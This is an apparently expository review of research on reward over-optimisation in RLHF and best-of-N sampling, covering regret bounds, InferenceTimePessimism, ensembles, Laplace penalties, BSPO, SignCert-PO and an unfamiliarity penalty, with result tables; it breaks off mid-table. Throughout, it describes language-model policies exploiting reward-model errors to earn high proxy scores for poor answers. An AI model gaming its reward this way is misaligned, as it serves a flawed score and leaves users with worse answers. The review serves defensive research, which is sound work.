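In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) study how much true reward a developer can expect from a finite number of samples, which limits of this kind do not show. They consider a single prompt, with rewards between 0 and a maximum R_max. They measure the reward model's quality by ε², its average squared error on the reference policy's responses. A method's regret is the shortfall in its expected true reward relative to that of a good policy π*, called the comparator.

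The regret depends on how well the reference policy covers the comparator's responses, measured by

C = E[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], averaged over responses y from π*

If the comparator produces only the best 1% of the reference policy's responses, in the same relative proportions, each of those responses becomes 100 times as likely, so C = 100. A larger C means poorer coverage.

The lower bound applies to every method that samples from the reference policy and scores the samples with the reward model. For any such method, and any C of at least 16 that the reference policy allows, there is a case in which the regret is at least

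¼ √(C ε²)

A reward model's average error can be small even when its errors are large on the few responses that matter. Suppose the mean squared error ε² is 0.0001, a typical error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The squared error could be zero on 99% of responses and 0.01 on the best 1%. The typical error on that 1% would be 0.1, which equals √(C ε²) with C = 100. Drawing more samples does not remove the resulting loss, because they add no information about the true reward.

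Best-of-N falls short of this limit. Up to a constant factor, and once N is large enough compared with C, its regret is at most

R_max C log(R_max/ε) / N + √(N ε²)

As N grows, the samples are more likely to include a response as good as the comparator's, which shrinks the first term. They are also more likely to include a badly overrated response, which increases the second.

A simplified case shows why the second term is unavoidable. Suppose a fraction 1/N of responses are worthless, but the reward model overrates each of them by √N ε. They add (1/N) × N ε² = ε² to the average squared error, which is compatible with the reward model's measured quality. Suppose also that the other responses have a true reward just below √N ε and accurate scores. Best-of-N draws at least one worthless response about 63% of the time, and then always returns a worthless one. The resulting loss is about √N ε.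 With ε = 0.01, this is 0.1 for N = 100 and 1, the whole reward scale, for N = 10,000. Best-of-10,000 can therefore usually return a worthless answer even when the reward model's typical error is only 0.01.

Choosing N to balance the two terms makes the regret shrink in proportion to ε^(2/3), whereas the lower bound shrinks in proportion to ε. Huang and colleagues prove that for some problems no choice of N does better. Leaving aside constants, logarithms and coverage, an ε of 0.001 gives best-of-N a regret of 0.01, compared with a lower bound of 0.001. The difficulty is that N must be large to find good responses, but keeping it small is the only way best-of-N limits the exploitation of errors.

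### How InferenceTimePessimism works

Huang and colleagues separate these jobs in an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism. It aims to sample from the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β χ²(π ‖ π_ref)

where the chi-squared divergence χ² is half the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² over the reference policy's responses. This equals (C − 1)/2 when C measures the coverage of π itself.

Penalising the chi-squared divergence limits how much reward-model error can distort the policy's expected reward. Let Δ be the size of the error on a response. The average of Δ under π equals the average of (π/π_ref) · Δ under the reference policy, which is at most √(C ε²) by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The penalty keeps C small, which limits this bound for any errors with a given mean square ε² under the reference policy. This approach is a form of pessimism that needs no uncertainty estimate for each response.

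The policy that maximises the objective is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · max{(r(x, y) − λ)/β, 0}

where λ is a cut-off that makes the probabilities add up to one. Responses scoring below λ get no probability, and above it the weight rises in a straight line instead of exponentially. The algorithm samples from this policy approximately:

1. Draw N responses from the reference policy and compute their proxy rewards.
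2. Sort the rewards and find the λ for which the average of max{(r − λ)/β, 0} over the N responses equals 1.
3. Draw up to N new responses, one after another. Accept each with probability (r − λ)/(R_max − λ) if its reward is above λ, and reject it otherwise.
4. Return the first accepted response. If there is none, return one more draw from the reference policy.

In their experiments, the researchers reused the first batch in the third step and fell back on best-of-N if the algorithm accepted nothing.

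For example, suppose R_max = 1, β = 0.1 and the first batch has rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. The cut-off is 0.65, because the two rewards above it exceed it by 0.15 and 0.35, which add up to 5β. A new response scoring 1.0 is always accepted, and one scoring 0.8 has a 43% chance. If new responses have the same five scores equally often, the algorithm returns the top one about 70% of the time and the second about 30%. With β = 0.3, the cut-off falls to 0.325 and the algorithm returns the top response 45% of the time.

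The protection comes from a cap on the weights, which prevents any response from becoming more than (R_max − λ)/β times as likely as under the reference policy. In the first example, the cap is 3.5. If one response in 10,000 is worthless but has a perfect score, the algorithm returns such a response about 0.035% of the time, however many samples it draws. A KL penalty with the same β multiplies the likelihood of a response scoring 1.0, relative to one scoring 0.2, by e^8, or about 3,000. Huang and colleagues note that this exponential weighting can fail to achieve the lower bound for every choice of β, and that rejection sampling from it can take exponentially many samples.

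For any fixed β and a large enough N, they prove that the regret is at most a constant times

√(C ε²) + β C + ε²/β

This bound does not grow with N. If β = √(ε²/C), all three terms equal √(C ε²), so the algorithm matches the lower bound up to a constant. It needs roughly R_max √C / ε samples, apart from a logarithmic factor. Performance can still decline with N if it starts above the guaranteed level, but it cannot fall below that level.

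To choose this β, a developer would have to know C and ε, which both depend on the unknown true reward. The guarantee also covers the worst errors compatible with ε², which may be much worse than the real ones. Huang and colleagues plotted the scores for one problem from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The best of their four reward models gave its top score to a correct answer. On such a prompt, best-of-N would keep improving as N grew, and pessimism would only limit the improvement.

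Best-of-N also does much better if no response is far more likely under the comparator than under the reference policy. Let C_∞ be the largest ratio π*/π_ref over all responses. Best-of-N with N at about C_∞ log(R_max/ε) has regret of at most about √(C_∞ ε²), up to a logarithmic factor. When answers are either right or wrong, the best policy can be the reference policy restricted to correct answers. All its responses then have the same ratio, so C_∞ equals C and a well-tuned best-of-N is nearly optimal. Huang and colleagues suspect that this is why their algorithm often had no significant advantage over best-of-N in tests on such questions.

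### Judging by win rate

Whether best-of-N is also good enough for open-ended answers depends on how success is measured. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) replace expected true reward with win rate. This is the probability that a policy's response has a higher true reward than one from the reference policy, with ties counting as half. Adam Block co-wrote both papers.

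Sriraman and Block also measure the reward model's quality differently, using the pairwise error, ε_pw. This is how often the proxy and the true reward disagree about which of two reference responses is better, again allowing for ties. Multiplying every proxy reward by ten changes the squared error, but it doesn't change the pairwise error or which response best-of-N picks. Reward models also learn from comparisons, so a developer may be able to estimate how often they rank pairs correctly.

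Their measure of closeness to the reference policy is

E_M = E[max{π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) − M, 0}], averaged over responses y from π_ref

E_M is the part of the comparator's probability that exceeds M times the reference policy's probability. If the comparator produces only the best 1% of reference responses, each of them is 100 times as likely under the comparator as under the reference policy, so E_M is zero at M = 100 and one half at M = 50.

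For best-of-N, Sriraman and Block prove that the shortfall in win rate is at most a constant times

N ε_pw log(1/ε_pw) + E_M, with M = N / log(1/ε_pw)

They also prove that every method has a case where its shortfall is at least a constant times the smallest possible value of M ε_pw + E_M. When N is well chosen, the two expressions match up to a logarithm, so no method can do substantially better than best-of-N in the worst case. Too large an N still does harm, as it does for expected reward.

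The two papers reach different conclusions because squared error limits the size of mistakes as well as their frequency. If ε is 0.01, the reward model can overrate one response in 100 by at most 0.1. InferenceTimePessimism benefits from this limit because its weights depend on the size of the scores. Pairwise error counts a reversal the same whether the true rewards are close or far apart. It sets no such limit, so best-of-N loses little by using only the order of the scores. When rewards are either 0 or 1, expected reward and win rate measure the same thing, and both papers find a well-tuned best-of-N nearly optimal.

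A small pairwise error doesn't guarantee a small loss in expected reward. Suppose the reward model gives the same top score to 1% of responses, and a tenth of these are worthless. The pairwise error is only about 0.001. Since the scores don't distinguish the worthless responses from the others, in the worst case any method picks a worthless one at least a tenth of the time. It then loses at least a tenth of the true reward available, and the pairwise error doesn't limit how large that reward is. A small squared error also doesn't guarantee a small pairwise error, because tiny errors can reverse many comparisons when most responses are nearly tied.

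Win rate suits a developer who wants answers that people usually prefer, but rare disasters barely affect it. A policy that is slightly better than the reference policy 99% of the time and disastrous 1% of the time has a win rate of 99%. Expected reward is the more relevant measure if the disasters are severe enough.

### A restriction to the top scores

Sriraman and Block also propose a restriction that stops best-of-N from getting worse as N grows. The developer chooses M, draws N responses and returns one at random from the top N/M by proxy reward, rounded up. With M = 100, the rule is identical to best-of-N up to 100 draws, and at 10,000 draws it picks at random from the top 100. As N grows, the rule approaches the policy that maximises expected proxy reward minus R_max times its E_M.

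No response can become more than M times as likely as under the reference policy in that limit. If one response in 10,000 is worthless but has the highest score, a rule with M = 100 returns such a response about 1% of the time, compared with 63% for best-of-10,000. The shortfall in win rate is at most a constant times

E_M + M ε_pw + 1/N

which does not grow with N. Sriraman and Block also construct cases in which the chi-squared policy, even with the best β, has a shortfall any number of times larger than this rule's. If the win rate is against some other policy, such as a stronger language model, similar bounds hold as long as no response is more than L times as likely under that policy as under the reference policy. The error terms then grow by the factor L, and the benefit of extra samples arrives more slowly.

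The extra samples help only slightly. Judged by the proxy reward, best-of-100 beats a random reference response 99.0% of the time, while a random choice from the top 1% does so 99.5% of the time. The rule mainly protects a developer who draws too many samples. It does not help if M is too large, and the right M depends on the pairwise error, which is unknown.

Realistic error rates also make these bounds uninformative. The proxy reward model that Dai and colleagues tested disagreed with the gold model on about 24% of pairs with familiar wording. At that rate, M ε_pw exceeds 1 at M = 5, even without constants and logarithms. A win rate cannot fall short by more than 1, so the bound rules nothing out. The theorem therefore gives more support to the form of the restriction than to any particular setting of it.

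### Reward variance and the risk of ending up worse

The results on coverage concern a limit on how far the policy can move from the reference policy, and this limit treats all moves to equally rare responses alike. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* uses an uncertainty estimate to penalise some moves more than others. It defines risk as the probability that the optimised policy's true reward is no higher than the reference policy's.

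The paper assumes that the observed rewards R equal the true rewards r* plus normal errors with a mean of zero and a covariance matrix Σ. The optimiser maximises the observed reward within a trust region, a limit on the size of the change:

½ (π − π_ref)ᵀ H (π − π_ref) ≤ δ

The matrix H determines how heavily each change in probability is penalised. If H is the identity matrix, a given change is penalised equally for every response. For small changes, a KL limit corresponds to dividing each squared change by the response's reference probability. Neither choice of H depends on how reliable the rewards are.

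For small steps, the choice with the lowest risk is H = Σ. To see why, let v be the change that a trust region would produce from the true rewards. The actual change, which uses the observed rewards, fails to raise the true reward exactly when R · v is zero or negative. This quantity is normally distributed with mean r* · v and variance vᵀΣv, so

risk = Φ(−(r* · v) / √(vᵀΣv))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A ratio of 1 gives a risk of 16% and a ratio of 2 gives 2.3%. Setting H = Σ makes the ratio as large as possible. Banerjee and colleagues compare this to the Sharpe ratio in finance, which divides an investment's return by its variability.

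If the errors are independent, the change in a response's probability is proportional to (R − c)/σ², where R is the response's reward and σ² is the variance of that reward. The baseline c is the average reward for the prompt, weighted by 1/σ². Suppose three equally likely responses have rewards of 5, 2 and 1 and variances of 9, 1 and 1. The baseline is 1.68, and the changes are proportional to 0.37, 0.32 and −0.68. The first two responses gain about equally, although the first has a much higher reward. Under an ordinary trust region, the changes are proportional to 2.33, −0.67 and −1.67, so only the response with the least reliable reward gains.

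Adding the same constant to every reward does not affect the update, because the baseline cancels it. An earlier theorem by Banerjee and colleagues gives the optimal policy as proportional to π_ref exp(R/(βσ²)), without a baseline, so adding a constant would change that policy. The exact solution to their problem subtracts a constant for each prompt before dividing by the variance.

The theorem assumes much more about the uncertainty estimate than the coverage results do. Σ must be the true covariance of the errors, and each response's error must average zero, so the theorem doesn't cover flaws that consistently earn too high a score. The steps must also be small enough that no response's probability reaches zero. Language models give most possible responses a tiny probability, so the steps allowed are too small to use.

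In simulations with 50 to 1,000 responses and known variances, the covariance-weighted region had a risk of 5% to 7%, compared with 16% to 19% for an unweighted one. An uncertainty penalty that subtracted a tenth of the variance from each reward did no better than the unweighted region, and subtracting the full variance raised the risk to between 20% and 33%. The errors in this model are unbiased, so responses with uncertain scores are not overrated on average, and a penalty steers the policy away from them needlessly. The argument for a penalty applies when the policy selects extreme scores, and small steps hardly do that.

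The advantage was less reliable outside the theorem's conditions. With steps 200 times the permitted size, the covariance-weighted region was still safer on average but riskier in one of 20 simulated problems. With a very uneven reference policy, weighting a KL limit by variance gave a risk of 37%, compared with 19% for an unweighted region without KL.

The covariance-weighted region is hard to impose on a language model, so the paper's practical algorithm, Risk-Aware Policy Optimization (RAPO), keeps PPO's usual KL limit and replaces the reward with (R − c)/σ², which loses the guarantee of lowest risk. Banerjee and colleagues tested RAPO with an ensemble of 20 reward models, using another reward model trained on human preferences as the true reward. At the loosest of five KL limits, ordinary PPO had a 64% probability of leaving a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model worse than its starting point.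 An uncertainty penalty reduced this only to 62%, while RAPO reduced it to 5%. For a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, the probabilities were 38%, 37% and 25%. This measure of risk counts a slight loss the same as a severe one and ignores the size of any gain, and the researchers acknowledge that an ordinary policy may achieve a higher reward when the reward estimates are accurate.

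## Defences tested against a gold reward model

The theory depends on assumptions about reward-model errors that a developer cannot check directly. Experiments with a gold model test defences on the errors that trained reward models actually make. They can also show whether a defence raises the highest gold score that optimisation reaches, or only stops the score from falling late in optimisation, which a developer could also achieve by stopping at the right moment.

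### Five reward models instead of one

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* describes the first systematic test of ensembles as a defence in RLHF for language models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold model had 7 billion, and the proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The policy generated two responses to each of 46,000 prompts, and the gold model labelled the better one. In a second version of the data, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They trained five reward models on the same data, varying only the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the examples. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

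For best-of-N, they drew 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Generating and scoring these took about 700 hours on A100 GPUs, or 42 minutes per prompt, so the largest values of N are a stress test and not a realistic way to answer questions. The same responses also give the gold score for every smaller N. Sort all M responses to a prompt by proxy reward. The i-th from the bottom wins in a random subset of size N with probability

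C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(M, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging the gold scores with these weights gives the expected score of best-of-N. At N = M, all the weight falls on one response per prompt, so the end of the curve is its noisiest part.

With the 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles finished up to about 30% above the average single reward model when the labels were clean and up to about 75% above it when they were noisy. Scores did not decline under the minimum or the variance penalty in either case, but the mean over-optimised when the labels were noisy. Over-optimisation was hard to observe in best-of-N without label noise, so much of the 30% gain probably came from picking better responses at a given N. With noisy labels, part of the gain also came from avoiding a decline.

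These percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on where zero falls on the scale. The gains look smaller in a prompt-by-prompt comparison. With noisy labels and N = 12,500, the mean beat the single models 57.8% of the time, the minimum 58.3% and the variance penalty 58.2%. Plain averaging therefore did about as well as the two pessimistic methods, even though its score had started to fall. With 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, the mean won 72.3% of the time and the variance penalty 73.8%.

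The ensemble helps partly because it protects against an unlucky training run. Some of the single reward models over-optimised and others did not, and their validation losses did not predict which. The one with the highest loss did not over-optimise, while others with lower losses did.

The rules differed more clearly under PPO. With the smallest proxies and noisy labels, policies trained on the mean won 50.8% of comparisons with policies trained on a single model. Those trained on the minimum won 57.9%, and those trained with the variance penalty won 59.0%. With the 44-million-parameter proxies and noisy labels, the variance among the members' scores rose about 2.5-fold under the mean but only about 20% under the variance penalty. This fits the idea that a policy trained on the mean can get a high reward for responses that some members overrate.

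The two pessimistic rules reduced over-optimisation in PPO but did not stop it on their own. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of gold score. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which substantially lowered the final gold score. At a KL divergence of 100 nats from the starting policy, the smaller penalty subtracts one point from the average reward and the larger one subtracts 20. With the smaller penalty, the ensembles' gold score stayed close to its peak even after 10,000 training steps instead of the usual 3,000. The main PPO comparison used the KL weight that gave each method its best final gold score, which a developer without a gold model could not identify.

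The ensemble required training five reward models and running all of them on every response. Four models usually did about as well as five, but three did noticeably worse.

The sample answers also show a limit of the gold score. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the PPO policy trained on one reward model kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. This repetition was the most obvious symptom of over-optimisation, and the pessimistic policies, trained with the minimum and the variance penalty, avoided most of it. But both gave the wrong distance to the airport, one 43 miles and the other about 70, when it is about 14 miles from the city centre.

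### Ensembles when the reward model is retrained

The researchers in that experiment collected all their comparisons before optimisation began, and asked whether ensembles would still help if developers kept collecting new ones. Wolf and colleagues partly answered this with ensembles that combined the reward models from successive rounds of RLHF. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions.

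With proxies of 70 million parameters, averaging the scores of the reward models from each round gave no significant gain over using the latest model alone. With 160 million, taking either the mean or the minimum score did much better. By the fourth round, both approached the gold score of the best method, a single reward model trained on all the comparisons so far. The single model needs one forward pass per response, whereas the ensemble needs one for each round, so once a developer has paid for fresh comparisons, this kind of ensemble adds computation without a clear gain. The result may not apply to ensembles whose members are trained on identical data, because these members had learned from the outputs of different policies.

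In the first round, the gold score fell below zero beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth, retraining on all the comparisons, a sample of them or only the newest kept the score positive there, as long as the policy restarted from its original version each time.

### Cheaper sources of uncertainty

Yang and colleagues tested whether an uncertainty penalty could be computed from a single reward model using a Laplace approximation. Their set-up is similar to that of the ensemble paper, whose first author, Thomas Coste, also co-wrote this one. They used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a proxy initialised from a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, and best-of-N with up to 12,500 samples.

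With the ordinary reward model, the gold score peaked and began to fall at large N. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation or the variance gave considerably better scores there. The two penalties performed similarly, though the variance was perhaps slightly better at smaller N. The main experiments used multipliers from 1 to 10, and a further test went up to 30. The largest multipliers hurt performance, especially with the standard deviation, so the multiplier still needs tuning.

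The Laplace approximation avoids training and storing extra reward models, but it requires a gradient for every response. It is less clear how much of an ensemble's benefit the approximation recovers, because the paper plots the single Bayesian model only against the single ordinary one. An ordinary ensemble also beat the single ordinary model by a wide margin, and giving its members Laplace penalties improved it further.

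The formula for that combination leaves out something useful. If n members give a response the variances Λ₁ to Λₙ, the ensemble's variance is

(Λ₁ + … + Λₙ) / n²

This assumes that the members' errors are independent, and it ignores how far apart their scores are. If two members score a response 2 and 12, each with a variance of 1, the mean is 7 and the combined variance is 0.5, with nothing added to the penalty for their disagreement. A rule that used both the members' variances and the disagreement between their scores might do better, but the paper does not test one. Its conclusion mentions gains in RLHF, although its results cover only best-of-N.

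Ahmed and colleagues also used an ensemble, but its members were separate heads on a shared model. They used a 1.3-billion-parameter model for both the policy and the proxy, a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, and training data with 25% label noise. Under ordinary PPO, the gold score rose and then fell. Using the lowest score from three heads largely prevented the fall and produced a gold score similar to that achieved with three separate reward models.

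The shared model needed only one pass through the comparisons, so it took about a ninth of the full ensemble's training. With only one pass for each separate member, the ensemble no longer prevented over-optimisation. But matching a three-member ensemble is a modest standard, because the earlier experiments found three members noticeably worse than four. Ahmed and colleagues suspect that many more heads would add more noise than useful diversity.

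### Behaviour-supported policy optimisation

These defences all adjust the score of a complete response. Behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), a token-based method from Dai and colleagues, is closer to a true restriction because it tries to stop the policy from using certain tokens at all. It relies on a reward model that also predicts the next token in the responses it was trained on.

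Given the prompt and the text so far, BSPO counts a next token as supported if its predicted probability is above a cut-off, which the researchers set at 0.0001.

Reinforcement learning assigns each token a value, Q(s, a), which is the reward that the policy can expect to collect from that token onwards. BSPO changes the definition to

Q(s, a) = Q_min, if a is unsupported

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[Q(s′, a′)], if a is supported

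Here r(s, a) is any reward given at that token, s′ is the text with a added, and a′ is the policy's next token. The full formula also multiplies the second term by a discount factor for future rewards. The floor, Q_min, should lie below every value an ordinary response could have. The main experiments set it at −15.

For example, suppose after a certain word the policy continues with supported tokens 90% of the time, earning an average reward of 4 in those cases. The other 10% of the time, it picks an unsupported token and receives −15. The word's value falls from 4 to 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−15) = 2.1, even though the word itself is supported. Training therefore discourages both unsupported tokens and the choices that tend to lead to them. Once the policy stops using unsupported tokens, the value returns to 4.

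Dai and colleagues prove that, with exact values and updates, this procedure keeps improving the policy until it reaches the best one, as measured by the proxy reward, that uses only supported tokens. The theorem does not cover responses that consist entirely of supported tokens and still receive too high a score.

Their check of the proxy against the gold model during ordinary PPO training suggests that such responses are common. Agreement was 75.91% for supported responses and 58.10% for unsupported ones. Two repetitions with different random seeds gave 71.56% against 62.25%, and 74.81% against 59.01%. Agreement was therefore higher for supported responses in all three runs, by 9 to 18 percentage points, but the proxy still misjudged about a quarter of the supported pairs. Unsupported responses also became more frequent as training went on, so some of the gap may come from stronger selection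 for overrated responses later in the run, and not from the unsupported tokens themselves.

The main experiments started from Alpaca-7B as the policy. The gold reward model had 8 billion parameters, and the proxies had 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion. Dai and colleagues compared BSPO with plain PPO, PPO with a KL penalty, PPO with ensembles of four reward models using either the minimum score or a variance penalty, and constrained PPO, which holds the proxy reward near a chosen cap.

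BSPO reached the highest gold score with all three proxies, and its score was still rising at the end of training. The scores of most other methods peaked and then fell. Constrained PPO held the proxy reward near the cap, but the gold score kept changing, so the level of the proxy reward alone was not enough to decide when to stop. BSPO also did not decline at KL divergences where KL-penalised policies were already getting worse. Unsupported tokens became more common under the older methods as over-optimisation set in, but remained rare under BSPO.

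The comparison may understate how well ensembles work, because Dai and colleagues define their ensemble rewards without a KL term, and the earlier experiments had needed a small KL penalty to stop the decline completely. DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit, won 62% of comparisons with the over-optimised PPO policy but only 26% with BSPO.

BSPO was not very sensitive to its settings. Cut-offs from 0.0001 down to 0.000001 worked, although 0.001 and 0.0000001 slowed improvement, and floors from −10 to −25 gave similar results. It also kept its advantage with 15% label noise. Its main practical drawback is that developers must train a special reward model and cannot use most ready-made ones. The researchers also acknowledge that, for unfamiliar prompts, there may be no response that the reward model can judge reliably.

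### A retest by the developers of a rival method

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) retested ensembles and BSPO alongside its own defence, SignCert-PO, and the method of Zhang and colleagues, which trains the policy against the worst reward model in a plausible set. The undefended baseline was Dr.GRPO, a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by its standard deviation.

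SignCert-PO rests on the idea that the most harmful errors are those that reverse the sign of a response's advantage, because training then reinforces a response it should suppress. For each response, the method computes how far the weights of the reward model's final layer would have to move to flip that sign:

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

where A is the advantage, h is the response's embedding and h̄ is the group's average embedding. It then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. Suppose that two responses both have an advantage of 1, but their embeddings lie at distances of 2 and 10 from the average. Their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.1. With ε = 0.2, the first keeps 60% of its advantage. The second gets a weight of −1, so training makes it less likely instead of more likely. The researchers set ε so that a chosen share of each batch has its sign reversed, for example 40% in a test with the smallest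 policy.

The experiments used Reddit summarisation and the AlpacaFarm instructions, with policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters. The gold model was an 8-billion-parameter reward model for the two smaller policies and GPT-4.1 Nano for the two larger ones. The table gives the final policies' win rates against reference responses, in per cent.

| Method | Summaries: Pythia 1B | Summaries: Qwen 1.5B | Summaries: Pythia 2.8B | Summaries: Qwen 3B | AlpacaFarm: Qwen 1.5B | AlpacaFarm: Qwen 3B |
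|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| No defence (Dr.GRPO) | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Ensemble with variance penalty | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
| Worst plausible reward model | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

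The ensemble did worse than no defence in all four summarisation tests. On AlpacaFarm, undefended training left both policies worse than they started, while training with the ensemble left them roughly at their starting level. BSPO was the best method for one policy but did much worse than undefended training for the two larger summarisation policies.

The ensemble result seems to contradict the 2023 experiments, perhaps partly because the two comparisons used ensemble members of different relative sizes. The 2023 experiments compared an ensemble of five reward models with a single model the same size as each member. Ono and colleagues used three smaller reward models, so that the ensemble had about as many total parameters as the single proxy. Their comparison is closer to the choice a developer with a fixed budget faces, since larger reward models are less prone to over-optimisation. Member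 size cannot be the whole explanation, though, because with the smallest policy on summarisation, the ensemble did no better when the researchers used larger reward models.

These results deserve some caution. The researchers had an interest in their own method doing well, although they chose every method's settings by its gold win rate. In four of the six tests, the figures for the ensemble and BSPO come from a single training run.

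Most of the table gives only final scores, so it cannot show whether a defence raised the peak gold score. Ono and colleagues checked this for the smallest policy on summarisation. Without a defence, the gold score peaked at about 100 nats and then declined. SignCert-PO finished above that peak, so stopping undefended training at its best point would not have matched it. SignCert-PO still needed a KL penalty, and its gold score also collapsed when the penalty's weight was 0.001.

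SignCert-PO and the ensemble of small reward models added almost no computing time per training step. BSPO took 25% to 32% longer than undefended training, and the worst-case method took 45% to 53% longer. Dai and colleagues describe BSPO's overhead as negligible, but they compare it with PPO, which, unlike Dr.GRPO, already trains a value function.

### The size of the tested models

The largest policies in these experiments have about 7 billion parameters. No published work appears to replicate the ensemble, Laplace or BSPO results at the scale of the leading models of 2025 and 2026. Testing against a gold model is also harder at that scale, because the gold model should be clearly better than the proxy, and a developer has no better model to test its best reward model against.

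The smaller experiments give conflicting results on how the benefit changes with model size. In the 2023 best-of-N tests with noisy labels, the variance penalty's win rate over single reward models was 61% with 7-million-parameter proxies, 58% with 44 million and 74% with 1.3 billion. In the summarisation tests by Ono and colleagues, SignCert-PO's lead over undefended training shrank from 39 percentage points with the 1-billion-parameter policy to about one point with the 3-billion-parameter policy. Its lead also narrowed when the proxy learned from more comparisons, which suggests that a defence helps less when the reward model is already good. But the larger policies also had a different gold model, so size alone may not explain the smaller lead.

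## Experiments on problems with checkable answers

In mathematics and programming, the true reward can be computed without a human judge or a gold model. For the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, a program extracts the number after a marker at the end of each response and compares it with the known answer. The true reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so its average is the accuracy. For code, a program runs each response against test cases. Unlike a gold model, an answer key does not share a reward model's biases. The methods that select responses have no access to the answer key for the problem being solved.

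These checks don't measure tone, helpfulness or safety, and for mathematics problems they usually cover only the final answer. A response with two mistakes that cancel out scores as well as a sound derivation, and a correct response in the wrong format may score zero. Test cases can miss bugs. A reward of 0 or 1 also gives every wrong answer the same score, whether it contains a small slip or is complete nonsense.

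### A penalty on unfamiliar responses

*From Curiosity to Caution* tests an uncertainty penalty for best-of-N that needs only one reward model. The method, called caution, adds a second network that learns to imitate part of the reward model:

1. Run the reward model on a response as far as its tenth layer, and take the output there as a description of the response.
2. Train a lighter network to predict this description, using up to 5,000 responses that the language model wrote to GSM8K training problems.
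3. For each new candidate, compute u, the squared distance between the predicted and actual descriptions.
4. Put the rewards and the values of u on a common scale, penalise each reward according to u, and return the candidate with the highest result.

The second network should predict well on responses like those in its training data and badly on unusual ones, so a large u indicates an unfamiliar response. Reinforcement learning researchers had already used this kind of prediction error for the opposite purpose, as a bonus that encourages an agent to explore. Training the predictor requires prompts but no labels.

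Strictly speaking, u measures how unusual a response is for the language model. The researchers use the language model's responses as a substitute for the reward model's training data. If the language model often writes a kind of response that the reward model never saw in training, u can be small even though the reward is unreliable.

The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the language model, a reward model from the OpenAssistant project (OASST), and up to 512 candidates per problem. The researchers trained the predictor only on GSM8K, but also tested it on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives accuracy in per cent at the best N and at N = 512.

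| Selection by | GSM8K: best N | GSM8K: N = 512 | MATH-500: best N | MATH-500: N = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard: best N | BIG-Bench Hard: N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward with penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Lowest u alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised accuracy at N = 512 by 9.6 points. A developer who knew the best N could have achieved most of that gain without the penalty, but accuracy would have peaked at 79.3%. The penalty raised that peak by 3.3 points and made the choice of N less critical. Some over-optimisation remained, because accuracy with the penalty still fell 1.5 points from its peak in the paper's figures, although the paper describes it as rising steadily with N.

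The benefit was smaller on MATH-500, where accuracy fell by about 2 points with the penalty and 3 without it. On BIG-Bench Hard, the penalty roughly halved a very large fall in accuracy.

### When dropping the reward model works best

On both unfamiliar benchmarks, the most accurate rule ignored the reward and returned the candidate with the lowest u, in effect using u itself as a reward. This can work if a language model's typical answers are right more often than its unusual ones, which is also why majority voting among sampled answers often helps. The result supports staying close to familiar responses, but it gives much less support to the idea that u shows which rewards to trust, because the rewards added nothing useful on these benchmarks.

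A penalty also doesn't help if an unfamiliar kind of problem raises u equally for every candidate, because the ranking stays the same. A threshold could reject all the candidates and trigger a fallback.

Part of the effect may come from formatting. Many questions in BIG-Bench Hard are multiple-choice or yes-or-no, so random guessing would score far above 1.7%. Many of the highest-reward responses probably contained no answer the checking program could read. They may have ignored the required format or reached the 1,024-token limit before finishing.

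The paper's examples from GSM8K show the same pattern. In one problem, Mandy must repay a $100 loan after three months at 2% interest a month. A response with a high reward gives the total as $105 and omits the required final line, while a response with a lower reward and more familiar features gives the correct $106 in the required format. On another problem, a wordy wrong answer without the final line ranked first of 1,000 by reward and 996th after the penalty. The researchers observe that most responses to the easier problems contain the right answer but some break the format, and that selecting by u filters out the ones that do.

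A developer could catch missing final lines with a simple text search. The paper does not compare caution with such a filter, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from better reasoning.

### How strong the penalty should be

On GSM8K, the researchers varied the strength of the penalty by changing λ from 0 (only the reward) to 1 (only u). They also tried a predictor that imitated a randomly initialised network instead of the reward model. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

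| λ | Best N: reward-model features | Best N: random features | N = 512: reward-model features | N = 512: random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.9 | 78.9 | 71.2 | 71.2 |
| 0.2 | 79.5 | 78.7 | 72.5 | 71.3 |
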